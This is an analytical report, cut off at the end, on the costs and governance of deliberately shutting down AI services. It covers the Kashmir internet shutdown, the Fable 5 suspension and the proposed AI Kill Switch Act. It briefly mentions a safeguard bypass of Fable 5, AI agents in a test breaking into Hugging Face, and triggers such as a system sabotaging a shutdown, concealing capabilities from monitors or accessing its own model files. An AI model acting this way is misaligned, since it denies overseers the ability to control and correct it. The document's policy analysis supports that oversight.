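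Even an outage that affects the best-known chatbots therefore shows only what happens when some providers are down. It gives some idea of what happens when a user's second choice fails too, which an outage at a single vendor can't. But people determined to use AI that morning could still find a working service, and everyone else had access again by around midday in California.

### Kashmir without the internet

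The better evidence about a shutdown of every AI provider comes from telecommunications. In August 2019 the Indian government revoked the special constitutional status of Jammu and Kashmir, and the authorities cut off the region's internet, mobile phones and landlines. Switching providers did not help people in the Kashmir Valley, because the order applied to every provider.

Service came back in stages. Most landlines were working again by early September, and many mobile phones could make calls from mid-October. Mobile internet returned in late January 2020, almost six months after the cut, but only at slow 2G speeds and only for 301 approved websites. The authorities lifted the restriction on websites in March 2020. Fast 4G service didn't return to the whole region until February 2021, 18 months after the shutdown began. How long the shutdown lasted for each person depended on the service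 they needed, so a trader who needed email was back at work long before a teacher who needed video calls.

Kashmiris found other ways to get online. Once trains were running again, they rode what they called the "Internet Express" to Banihal, a town beyond the valley, and paid up to 300 rupees (about $4) for an hour in an internet café. The government opened some public internet counters, where students queued to fill in examination forms. When the government restored access to approved websites, many people used VPNs to reach the rest.

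These workarounds took a lot of effort and recovered only a little of the internet's value. A student could apply for a university place from Banihal, but a company that served foreign customers online couldn't send its staff there every day. The share replaced was therefore well above zero for a few urgent tasks and close to zero for continuous work. An AI shutdown in one country might leave a similar pattern, although people could usually reach a foreign AI service through a VPN without travelling.

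Estimates of the economic loss differ widely. In December 2019 the Kashmir Chamber of Commerce and Industry estimated that the valley had lost 178.8 billion rupees (about $2.5 billion) and almost half a million jobs over about four months. Top10VPN, a website that reviews VPN services, estimated that India's many internet shutdowns in 2019, of which Kashmir's was the longest, cost a total of $1.3 billion, about half the chamber's figure for Kashmir alone.

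The Chamber counted losses from the whole crisis. The government had told tourists to leave days before the shutdown, security forces restricted movement, and many shopkeepers closed in protest. Hotels would have been empty even with working internet. The Chamber estimated the losses sector by sector from the region's 2017–18 output, and as a business lobby it had a reason to want a large figure. Top10VPN tried to isolate the cost of losing the internet, but it multiplied a daily rate by the length of the shutdown, a method that has problems over long periods. Neither figure shows how much an additional month without the internet cost.

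The internet shutdown in Kashmir shows that a government can stop every provider of a service in one region for months. The government could do this because internet access runs through cables and towers owned by a few licensed companies, but AI doesn't always need an internet connection.

### What full coverage of AI would have to include

Hosted services such as ChatGPT and Claude would be the easiest AI systems to shut down, though their developers would also have to stop the copies that cloud companies sell for them.

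Many businesses also run models themselves, on their own or rented servers. The developer of such a model may have no way to switch it off, and may not know where it is running. Some of these models are built into products such as cameras, phones and accounting software, and the owners may not think of those products as AI.

Foreign providers would keep operating unless their own governments joined the shutdown. If only the United States acted, an American insurer might turn to a Chinese service. Chinese companies would then gain customers, which would give them, and perhaps their government, a reason to stay out of the shutdown.

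Open-weight models are the hardest to include in a shutdown, because withdrawing the original download doesn't remove the copies people already have. These models are weaker than the best closed ones, but not by a huge margin. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its Intelligence Index. According to SiliconANGLE that month, the Chinese company Xiaomi reported a score of 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, compared with 45 for GLM-5.3 and 44 for Kimi K3, which are also Chinese open-weight models.

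The share of the work that an open-weight model could do would have to be measured job by job, because the index combines results from several tests and jobs differ in how much ability they need. A model that scores 46 may sort insurance claims as well as one that scores 58, but a programmer working on a hard problem might find it useless. A gap of about 12 points therefore doesn't mean that an open-weight model could do four-fifths of the work.

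That makes open-weight models a good fallback for many users. After the September outages, some commentators suggested that companies keep small ones on their own computers for when cloud services fail. A local copy doesn't depend on Memphis, AWS or anyone's routing. But there wouldn't be enough capacity for everybody at first. The strongest open-weight models need expensive hardware, so most people would have to use them through hosting companies, which could be overloaded on the first day, like the remaining providers in the invented example.

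The same copies make the shutdown incomplete, and how much that matters depends on the reason for it. If one company's model has a dangerous flaw, other developers' open-weight models may be harmless, and letting people use them would reduce the losses at little risk. If any system above a certain level of ability is dangerous, open-weight models below that level are an acceptable fallback, but only until someone publishes one that exceeds it. If open-weight models are already dangerous, every surviving copy leaves some of the danger in place.

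If a government exempted open-weight models from an AI shutdown, or failed to find them, the shutdown would cost less but would also stop less AI. For example, an insurer that kept an open-weight model on its own server for emergencies would lose less money when hosted services went off, but it would still be running AI.

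## AI services that were switched off on purpose

The best-documented deliberate shutdowns of AI services all left most AI running. Users lost one model, app or vendor each time, and they could usually move to another the same day. The table lists five of these shutdowns in order.

| What stopped | Notice to users | Duration | Coverage | Main substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | A day at most | About four weeks | One service in one country | Other AI tools, or ChatGPT through a VPN |
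| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, August 2025 | None | A day or two for paying users | One model in one app | GPT-5 |
| GPT-4o in ChatGPT, February 2026 | 15 days | Permanent | One model in one app | GPT-5.2 |
| Anthropic's products in the US government, from February 2026 | Up to six months | Meant to be permanent | One vendor, for one customer | OpenAI, Google and xAI |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | About an hour, for those who saw the announcement | 19 days | Two models, worldwide | Claude Opus 4.8 and rival models |

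### How Claude Fable 5 went offline

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, at twice the price of Claude Opus 4.8. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that customers could use it the same day through Anthropic's API (the interface other companies' software uses to send requests to a model), Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Foundry. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to a small group of partners, who used it to find and fix security flaws.

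On Thursday evening Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and resells its models, told officials that its researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) gives two accounts of what happened next. An official said the administration had spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time, gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and wouldn't explain the threat.

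Both models were still online when the 90 minutes ran out. Anthropic received a written directive at 5:21 p.m., according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The directive was an export-control order that took effect immediately. It barred only foreign nationals from the two models, whether they were in the United States or abroad, and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone.

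The government apparently wanted the models taken offline. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports, citing a US official, that Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night after realizing that the letter required this. Lutnick reportedly replied that this was the goal.

The programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted Anthropic's statement in a blog post, *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, and wrote at 9:01 p.m. that he could still use the model. He then recorded when his access ended by running a script that sent the model "hi" about once a minute. It responded at 9:57 and failed at 9:59, nine hours after the government's call and more than four and a half hours after the letter. Anyone who read the announcement when Willison did had about an hour to finish something, but most users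 probably found out when the model stopped responding.

The effect on users depended on how they were using Fable 5. *The Amazon phone call that switched off Fable 5 for every enterprise* (The State of AI, 2026) reports that running sessions began to fail and that teams that had spent the week building Fable 5 into their agents got error messages. According to the newsletter Claude Marketplaces, new sessions opened with the user's default model or Opus 4.8, while programs that specified Fable 5 by name got an error. Willison's error message included an instruction to use Opus 4.8 instead. Changing a model name is easy enough, but someone had to be available to do it on a Friday night.

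Some companies may not have known they were affected. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned that some software automatically adopts the latest model, so a company could depend on Fable 5 without anyone there having chosen it. The firm advised customers to search their systems for the model's names and for any software that might still send requests to it. It added that moving to Opus 4.8 might also require a review, for example if a customer's contract or an industry regulation limited which models a company could use.

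Amazon also withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5. IsDown, a website that tracks cloud failures, reproduces Amazon's notice in its entry *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). In the notice, Amazon says Anthropic had asked it to revoke access "for all users in all regions". IsDown filed this under "Outage in AWS" and rated it minor. Anyone who counts AI outages from such records should therefore check whether some were deliberate shutdowns.

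### Anthropic's objection and the staged return

Anthropic complied but argued the order was unjustified. It said the bypass amounted to asking the model to read a particular piece of software and fix its flaws, and had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. It added that other public models could find them without a bypass. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a fair and transparent legal process. It thought the standard applied here would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry.

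Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, had seen Amazon's report and also thought the response was out of proportion. But a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had been overconfident and could have avoided the order by fixing the problem or pausing access when officials first raised it.

Anthropic later tested the claim about other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 and two rival models found the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code showing how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could do that too. If this is right, switching off Fable 5 did little to keep that capability from attackers, who could have used any of the eight. However, Anthropic ran these tests on its own product during a dispute about it, and they covered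 only the vulnerabilities in the report. Officials may have worried more about what someone else might get the model to do next.

The people who ordered the shutdown also wanted the service back, which is unusual when a shutdown is deliberate. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that the administration hoped Anthropic would fix the problem and return Fable 5 to general release "as soon as possible". Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. A US official told Axios that government testers rejected the company's first changes as inadequate, and that the company then made more.

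Access then came back in stages:

- **26 June:** the government approved Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations.
- **30 June:** it lifted the export controls on both models.
- **1 July:** Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own platforms. Customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft got it back slightly later.

The end of the suspension didn't fully restore what some users had lost, because the model came back more restricted. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but it also more often stopped harmless requests during ordinary programming and sent them to Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes users' complaints about blocked questions in basic biology and tighter limits on coding.

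On 23 June, in the middle of the suspension, an ordinary outage disrupted Anthropic's website, API and coding tool. Anthropic's *Elevated error rate across multiple models* (2026) shows that engineers began investigating at 14:19 UTC and had a fix in place 34 minutes later. Users who had moved from Fable 5 to another Claude model could have lost access to that model too for about half an hour, but those who had moved to a competitor would not have been affected.

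### What Fable 5's users lost

The best evidence on losses comes from a study of programmers. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, can add a line to a programmer's work that names the model that helped. Hua used these lines to find pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) and checked whether each one was merged within seven days.

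During the suspension, Fable 5's share of the developers' pull requests fell from 82.3 percent to 0.9 percent, and 74.6 percent named Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 scores 10.8 points lower than Fable 5 on SWE-Bench Pro, a standard set of coding problems.

Hua compared these developers with 8,908 others who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5, to separate the effect of losing Fable 5 from other events in those weeks. The first group's merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher when Fable 5 was available than during the suspension. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.4 points lower to 4.3 points higher, so the true effect could be zero. The developers also did not slow down. They opened 4.8 pull requests a day before Fable 5 came out, 5.0 during the suspension and 5.2 after it ended, although Hua had no reliable comparison group for these counts.

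In these data, however, a merge is a weak sign of good work. In a sample of 2,019 pull requests, the developers had merged 95 percent themselves, and 90 percent had no approval from anyone else. Before Fable 5 existed, the 297 developers were getting 92.7 percent of their pull requests merged, which left little room for improvement. If Opus 4.8 needed three attempts at a problem that Fable 5 would have solved in one, the developer lost time, but the pull request looks the same. The data also can't show which difficult jobs people put off until July.

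Even a perfect measure would have captured only the difference between Anthropic's best model and its second best. These developers had replaced nearly all of the service, so their small losses don't show how much AI as a whole was worth to them. Three days was also too short to become dependent on Fable 5. Companies could not have dismissed staff because of it in that time, and programmers still remembered how to work with the model they had used the week before. Some large companies hadn't started using it. Microsoft had removed Fable 5 from an internal tool on 10 June because Anthropic insisted on keeping customers' data for 30 days.

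MacRumors' *Anthropic Launches Claude Fable 5, Its First Public Mythos-Class Model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had planned to include the model in its subscriptions only until 22 June and then charge extra, so the suspension took away about ten days of included use. When the model returned, Anthropic included it again, at first for up to half of a subscriber's weekly limit, and eventually kept it in subscriptions until 12 July, so subscribers who could wait got most of that time back.

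Many users didn't return immediately. In the two weeks after access resumed, only 26.9 percent of the developers' pull requests named Fable 5. The developers may have found Opus 4.8 good enough, or the new filter and the prospect of extra charges may have discouraged them.

The suspension affected two models, one of which few European and Asian businesses could have used anyway, but trade coverage sometimes made it sound much worse. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, described those businesses as "locked out of their AI infrastructure" for 19 days. The article is more convincing when it quotes Alex Szabo, the founder of TeakCharge, who advises companies to write a second model into their contracts. Customers who had done that by 12 June would have had little to do.

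### Italy's ChatGPT block in 2023

Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT at the start of April 2023. It said OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April, after changing its privacy practices.

Italy's block on ChatGPT is best known for a claim that Italian programmers' output fell by half. The claim comes from *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), which Kreitmeir and Raschky finished while the block was still in force. They compared more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France before and after the block began.

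The chance that an Italian developer would publish a release, a finished version of a program ready for others to install, fell by half. On an average day about 2.4 percent of developers in the sample published one, and the estimated drop for Italians was 1.2 percentage points. This estimate is very uncertain, since the paper's standard error is compatible with a fall of anywhere between a tenth and nine-tenths. The drop appeared only among users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile, and it was significant only on the first two working days, 3 and 4 April. Three broader measures of the same developers' activity showed no significant change.

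A team could also postpone a release from Monday to Wednesday without having done any less programming. Kreitmeir and Raschky argue that getting round the block took developers time, and they support this with data on Google searches for VPNs and use of Tor, software that hides a user's location by passing traffic through several other computers. Both rose significantly in Italy compared with a weighted mix of other EU countries that had followed similar trends before the block. But these figures cover the whole population, so they can't show that the developers who published fewer releases were the ones looking for a VPN.

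The two economists' later paper found no significant overall change in the first days, but Bonabi and colleagues estimated a fall of 8.7 percent immediately after the block began, which is larger than their estimate for the whole four weeks. They also found that searches for VPNs returned to their earlier level once the block ended. They warn that evasion makes the measured loss smaller than the loss from a ban that people couldn't escape.

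Developers who obeyed the block still had other AI tools, such as GitHub Copilot. ChatGPT was only four months old, so hardly anyone had built a business process around it. The recovery within days is good evidence that people in 2023 could quickly replace a new and leaky service. We should not expect the same of a company whose AI agents now handle its customers' orders.

### The two withdrawals of GPT-4o

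OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, and gave notice only the second time. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed its older models from the app. Many users objected. Some had adjusted their work to GPT-4o, and others treated it as a companion and found GPT-5 cold. Within a day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying users, and soon added that the company would give plenty of notice before retiring it again.

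On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT on 13 February. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead.

It is hard to tell how much the 15 days' notice helped, because a lot else had changed. OpenAI had released GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, with settings that let people choose a warmer tone, partly in response to the complaints of August. Users had known for six months that GPT-4o might be withdrawn. OpenAI also had more reason not to reverse its decision, because it faced lawsuits alleging that the model had encouraged vulnerable people to harm themselves.

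Fewer people were also using GPT-4o. OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, but that figure understates demand because most users had free accounts and couldn't choose it. If one user in 20 paid, 0.1 percent of all users would be 2 percent of those who could choose it.

The protests show that a substitute can work for one purpose and fail for another. GPT-5 could correct an email at least as well as GPT-4o, so people who used ChatGPT for correspondence lost almost nothing, but those who talked to GPT-4o every evening lost something that a more capable model didn't replace. With two weeks' notice, they could do little except say goodbye. After both withdrawals, developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API for a time, so the model wasn't completely gone.

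### The US government's phase-out of Anthropic

The longest notice in any of these cases was up to six months, and it came from a customer, the US government. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk". According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, the company had declined to supply a version of its model without guardrails against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Defense Department and some others up to six months to phase them out.

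Agencies that could switch easily did so within days. The State Department, for instance, moved its internal chatbot to GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model. Switching was harder for the armed forces because they used Claude on classified networks, where a replacement needs security approval before installation. The government was willing to keep using Claude for up to six months after calling its supplier a risk, which suggests that officials expected an immediate stop to do real damage.

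The phase-out did not go to plan. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the order to agencies, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation of the company. In June, with about two months of the original six left, the government approved Mythos 5 for selected organisations, which *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes as government ones. Some officials may therefore have started using Anthropic's newest model while others were being told to remove its older ones. By 1 July, when Fable 5 came back, relations between the company and the administration were a "fragile truce", according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026).

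The six months ran out in late August. A court had partly blocked the order, and the government's own dealings with Anthropic partly contradicted it, so the case can't show the effects of a completed withdrawal. The six-month deadline does give a rough idea of how long a large organisation thinks it needs to replace one AI vendor when several competitors are eager for the work. Replacing all AI vendors at once with people and simpler software would presumably take longer.

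### The untested case: a long stop of every provider

Nobody has yet switched off every AI provider, even for a day. In all five cases, users could switch to a model of roughly similar ability. Only one permanent withdrawal has been completed, and it removed a model that few people still used.

Even taken together, the five losses don't show what would happen without other providers, because other providers were running each time. A longer loss wouldn't show this either. Hua's developers would still have been working with Opus 4.8 if they had gone another 19 months without Fable 5.

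The suspension of Fable 5 is much better evidence about whether a model can be switched off at all. Anthropic and the companies that resold the model removed it worldwide on the evening the order arrived. They could do this because the model ran only on computers they controlled, and because Anthropic obeyed an order it thought was wrong.

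## Ordering a shutdown and keeping it in force

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 although it disagreed with the order, then kept the model offline for 19 days while its customers waited. An accidental outage involves neither decision, because the operator, its customers and the government all want the service back. A deliberate shutdown requires someone to stop a working service because of harm that may not have happened yet, then refuse to restart it while users complain and competitors take its customers. Outages are therefore good evidence of how well people can repair a service, but almost no evidence of whether they would choose to stop one or keep it stopped.

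### Stops that people fail to make

People may not press a stop button even when it is within reach. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Perez describes surveillance video of riders passing the man for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked button beside them. He died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to use the buttons, and when the same escalator trapped a woman in July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes.

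Trained people hesitate too. Pilots are supposed to abandon a landing and go around if their approach is unstable, but Perez cites a finding that they do so only about 3 percent of the time. Pilots who continue usually land safely, which makes it easier to continue the next time. An AI developer could form the same habit after ignoring warnings and seeing no harm follow.

After someone orders a stop, people who lose money from it will try to end it. Companies sued within weeks of the US government's 2010 halt to deepwater drilling, and a federal judge blocked the order. The government withdrew it and issued a new one.

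A company can also obey an order in a way that defeats its purpose. When a court told Apple to let apps link to outside payment pages, Apple allowed the links, charged a commission on the resulting purchases, and added a warning screen that the judge found was meant to discourage users. An appeals court upheld the contempt finding but narrowed the remedy, and the Supreme Court has agreed to hear the case. A shutdown order would need the same continuing supervision, because officials can't assume a company has stopped a model just because the public can no longer reach it.

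### When a shutdown is worth its cost

The simplest rule for the decision is to stop when the expected harm is greater than the cost of stopping:

**probability of the harm × size of the harm > cost of stopping**

In the earlier example, a year without any AI provider caused a loss of 12,775 invented units if users had notice and 20,075 if they didn't. Suppose a model could cause a harm of 1,000,000 in the same units. Dividing each loss by that harm gives the probability above which the shutdown is worth ordering, which is about 1.3 percent if users have prepared and 2.0 percent if they haven't. At a probability of 1.6 percent, the expected harm is 16,000, so officials should order the shutdown only if users are prepared.

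These figures assume that the shutdown prevents the whole harm. It may not, if copies of the model survive elsewhere or the harm is already under way. The threshold rises as the shutdown becomes less effective:

| Share of the harm that stopping prevents | Threshold with preparation | Threshold without preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.3% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| 10% | 12.8% | 20.1% |

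If an AI system spreads while officials wait for better evidence, they may become more certain of the danger as a shutdown becomes less able to prevent it.

Nobody can estimate the probability of a catastrophe precisely enough to tell 1.3 percent from 2.0 percent, and AI experts' estimates differ by much more than that. The rule won't settle close cases, but it separates disagreements about the danger from disagreements about the losses from stopping, which people often confuse.

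It also leaves out who bears the losses. Suppose a shutdown would lose the developer 5,000 in revenue, and the developer is worth 50,000, so it can't lose more than that however large the harm is. If it considered only its own losses, it would shut the system down only when the probability of the harm passed 10 percent. An official who would be blamed for a disaster, but would pay none of the cost of a shutdown, might order one too readily.

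### False alarms

At a probability of 2.0 percent, which is near the rule's threshold, about 49 of every 50 shutdowns would prove unnecessary, and the 50 together would cost about as much as the one disaster they prevented. That is still a fair trade, but each of the 49 would look like a mistake in hindsight, and an official who had ordered two or three of them might not dare to order another.

A false alarm costs much less if the shutdown ends quickly. In the invented example, the first ten days of an unannounced stop cost only about 890. If officials could find out within those ten days whether the danger was real, and extend the stop if it was, stopping would be worthwhile at a probability of real danger of about 0.09 percent. Officials who have a procedure for lifting a shutdown can therefore justify ordering one on weaker evidence. Without such a procedure, they have to allow for the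 shutdown lasting a year.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The United States has no law written specifically for ordering a shutdown of AI systems. The government used an export-control order against Fable 5 and, Perez notes, never stated the order's legal basis. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 that would create a procedure for ordering a shutdown. Two days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

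The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover companies that offer an AI system to others through an API or a hosted service. It would apply only if developing the system would take more than $100 million of computing at current cloud prices and the company earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year. Officials would update these definitions every year. A covered company would have to be able to stop the system from running, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the system down completely.

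The secretary of homeland security could issue an emergency order after determining that one of four things had happened outside structured testing:

- Something sabotaged or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system did something its developer or operator hadn't intended, and this killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in economic damage.
- The system concealed a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
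- The system pursued a goal that its developer or operator hadn't intended, for instance by changing its safety restrictions or gaining access to its own model files without permission.

Three of these can happen before anyone gets hurt, but all of them are events, so the secretary couldn't issue an emergency order just because experts put the chance of a disaster at 5 percent. Yet the decision rule could easily support a shutdown at that level. The bill mentions "credible risk" only in a list of points to consider when writing the rules for companies.

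That list also contains the graduated measures, from slowing a system down or disabling one of its abilities to suspending it or shutting it down. Fallbacks and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure are on it too. The secretary would have to consider all of these but wouldn't have to require a fallback. That matters to the businesses whose worries about continuity TechRepublic reported in *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026).

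An emergency order would have to be proportionate to the incident. Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, points out that the company itself would carry out the order, since the bill gives officials no access to its servers. The company would have to preserve the model's files and operating records, confirm that it had complied, and tell users about the order and its likely effect on them "to the extent practicable". Users would learn of the order only after it was issued, so they might get no advance notice.

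The company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, and could go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Asking the secretary wouldn't suspend the order, and if the secretary didn't reply within five days, the request would fail automatically.

A company could be fined up to $2 million a day for ordinary violations and up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The larger fine would total $7.3 billion over a year, enough to ruin a company near the $500 million threshold. A company earning more than $20 million a day from its model could take in more by defying the order than it paid in fines. But the attorney general could also sue, and ignoring a court is riskier than paying a fine.

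As of 26 November 2026, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). PolicyRisk, a website that tracks legislation, listed at least 11 cosponsors by early October, including two Republicans. Lieu wants the bill passed before the new Congress begins on 3 January. Otherwise he will have to reintroduce it, but he will be in a stronger position then because House Democrats have elected him caucus chair and will hold the majority. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in such bills but considers their timing uncertain because Republicans will still hold the White House.

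Another bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, covers risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, which could provide some of the evidence needed for a shutdown decision. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic author is rewriting it and may go ahead without her Republican partner.

### What the Act would leave running

The secretary could issue an emergency order only to the company where the incident had happened. Users would therefore usually still have substitutes, and the losses would be closer to those from an outage at one vendor than to those from a general shutdown.

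The Act would also not cover many systems. It exempts companies that offer a system only for personal, academic or non-commercial use, and it doesn't apply to companies that earn less than $500 million from their systems. It also wouldn't stop existing copies of open-weight models. Perez adds that the Act's measures don't cover chips, the power supply or the servers that run an agent's program, and that the Act doesn't specify the order in which a company should take the measures.

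The two events that Lieu and Moran's supporters cite most might not have triggered it either. The break-in at Hugging Face began in one of OpenAI's own tests and involved a model that OpenAI hadn't released, as Broadband Breakfast notes. A lawyer could argue that the agents were no longer in a test once they attacked another company's real systems, but the bill doesn't settle the question. The bypass that led to Fable 5's suspension isn't on the list of triggers. The Act could still have helped in both cases by requiring companies to maintain a working way to stop their systems.

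### Objections and replies

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, objects to the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He thinks the government is very unlikely to be able to use a kill switch quickly enough to stop a cyberattack, and far more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to do what the law requires and then stop competing on safety. He argues that the bill could put American developers at a disadvantage, because American law doesn't govern Chinese systems. He also thinks any government switch for a communications technology threatens free speech. Congress considered an "internet kill switch" in 2010 and dropped it partly for that reason.

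Supporters reply that somebody has to have this authority. In Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argues that no law now guarantees that the companies with the most powerful models can shut those models down. Moran says he wants AI development to continue, with humans able to control it.

Thierer is probably right about speed. Hugging Face's staff and software stopped the July break-in before anyone knew whose agents were responsible, and no federal department could have acted sooner. A government order would be more useful afterwards, if the developer didn't want to shut the agents down.

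His worry about misuse is reasonable, but rejecting the bill wouldn't remove the risk. The government has already used export-control powers to have a model withdrawn worldwide, without publishing its evidence. Under the bill, it would have to identify an incident, report to Congress and defend the order in court. However, the bill doesn't repeal the export-control powers, so a government that disliked those conditions could use these powers again.

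### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near-harms. He set aside 80 of its 1,480 incidents to develop his method. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, then independently classified the other 1,400 using definitions he had fixed beforehand. He resolved their disagreements by a set procedure and decided the hard cases himself. After he removed incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, 1,213 remained.

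Nothing stopped the system in 972 of them, or 80 percent. The table shows what did so in the other 241.

| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| The company withdrew or suspended it | 76 |
| A government agency ordered it | 58 |
| A court ordered it | 41 |
| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| An automatic cutoff worked in time | 32 |

People and institutions made 209 of the 241 stops, and the kind of device that "kill switch" suggests made the other 32. In 340 of the 972 incidents with no stop, a stop was available but unused. In another 506, Perez judged that the technology existed but nobody had clear legal authority to use it or require its use. The technology was missing in the remaining 126.

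The balance between legal and technical obstacles was different for agents and other systems that act with little supervision. When nobody stopped one of these systems because something was missing, the gap was legal in only 14 percent of cases and technical in the rest. A law that lets an official order a shutdown won't help much with these systems until someone builds a way to carry out the order. Even so, 32 percent of incidents with these systems ended in a stop, compared with 18 percent for the least autonomous systems.

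The 80 percent is not the share of cases in which people wrongly let dangerous AI run. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete didn't count as a stop, so an incident in which a security robot bumped into a child counts as unstopped, although the shopping mall docked its robots within days. Stops that prevented all harm may also be missing from the database. Many of the incidents involve fake images and other content that was already circulating, so switching off the model would have changed little.

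The division into legal and technical gaps is weaker evidence, because Perez decided in advance to treat harms from content on platforms as legal gaps. The two models' labels for what had stopped the system matched in 80 percent of incidents, but their labels for whether a stop had been feasible matched in only 60 percent. When Perez rechecked 24 difficult incidents on which the labels had matched, he changed the labels for five. Still, the shortage of automatic stops is hard to explain as a classification error, and it is consistent with the escalator and cockpit cases, where the outcome depended on someone's decision.

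### Laws for stopping and the missing rules for restarting

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three of those, from the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam, apply to an AI system in operation. The EU's AI Act requires a stop button on high-risk systems, but no public authority may press it. California's rule requires a provider to revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours if the customer alters a system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The system keeps running for everyone else.

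The leading developers' policies cover delaying or withholding a model, not shutting down one already running. OpenAI's policy, for example, commits the company to halting development when a model reaches a "critical" level of danger, until the company has specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026, OpenAI couldn't rule out that a model called Astra had reached that level in cybersecurity. It paused the internal work that didn't meet stricter security controls and continued the rest.

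None of the 40 documents fully explains when a stopped system may start again. The bill before the U.S. House of Representatives has the same gap. Its emergency orders would have no expiry date, and it sets no test that a company could pass to have an order lifted. Operators don't need such a rule after an outage, because they restart the service as soon as it works. That can't be the test after a deliberate shutdown, because the service may have been working all along.

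Aviation offers a better model. American regulators kept the Boeing 737 MAX on the ground for 20 months, until they had approved new flight-control software and new pilot training. During Fable 5's suspension, the government and Anthropic worked out the conditions for its return. The PAUSE Act, a failed Californian bill on chatbots, included a restart rule for a much smaller stop. If a user showed signs of crisis twice within 72 hours, the chatbot would have had to stop answering until a human moderator reviewed the conversation and decided what to do.

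A restart rule for AI would have to name who decides, what evidence they need and who checks it, since a developer that is losing money every day shouldn't be the only judge of its own repair. By the end of the first year in the invented example, users lose only 20 a day. They would lose 7,300 over a second year, so under the decision rule it would be worth keeping AI off if the chance of the harm in that year were above 0.7 percent. The case for keeping it off can get stronger as people adapt, while the developers' reasons for restarting remain as strong as before.

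### The Off Switch and the Halt

In 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that thinks the present course of AI development is likely to lead to human extinction, made a much broader proposal. It wants governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development and use internationally. Governments would then use it for a "Halt", a coordinated and open-ended stop to the most capable AI. Weaker systems could keep running, so users might have a fallback that they would not have if all AI were shut down.

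A Halt would require several capacities that governments mostly lack:

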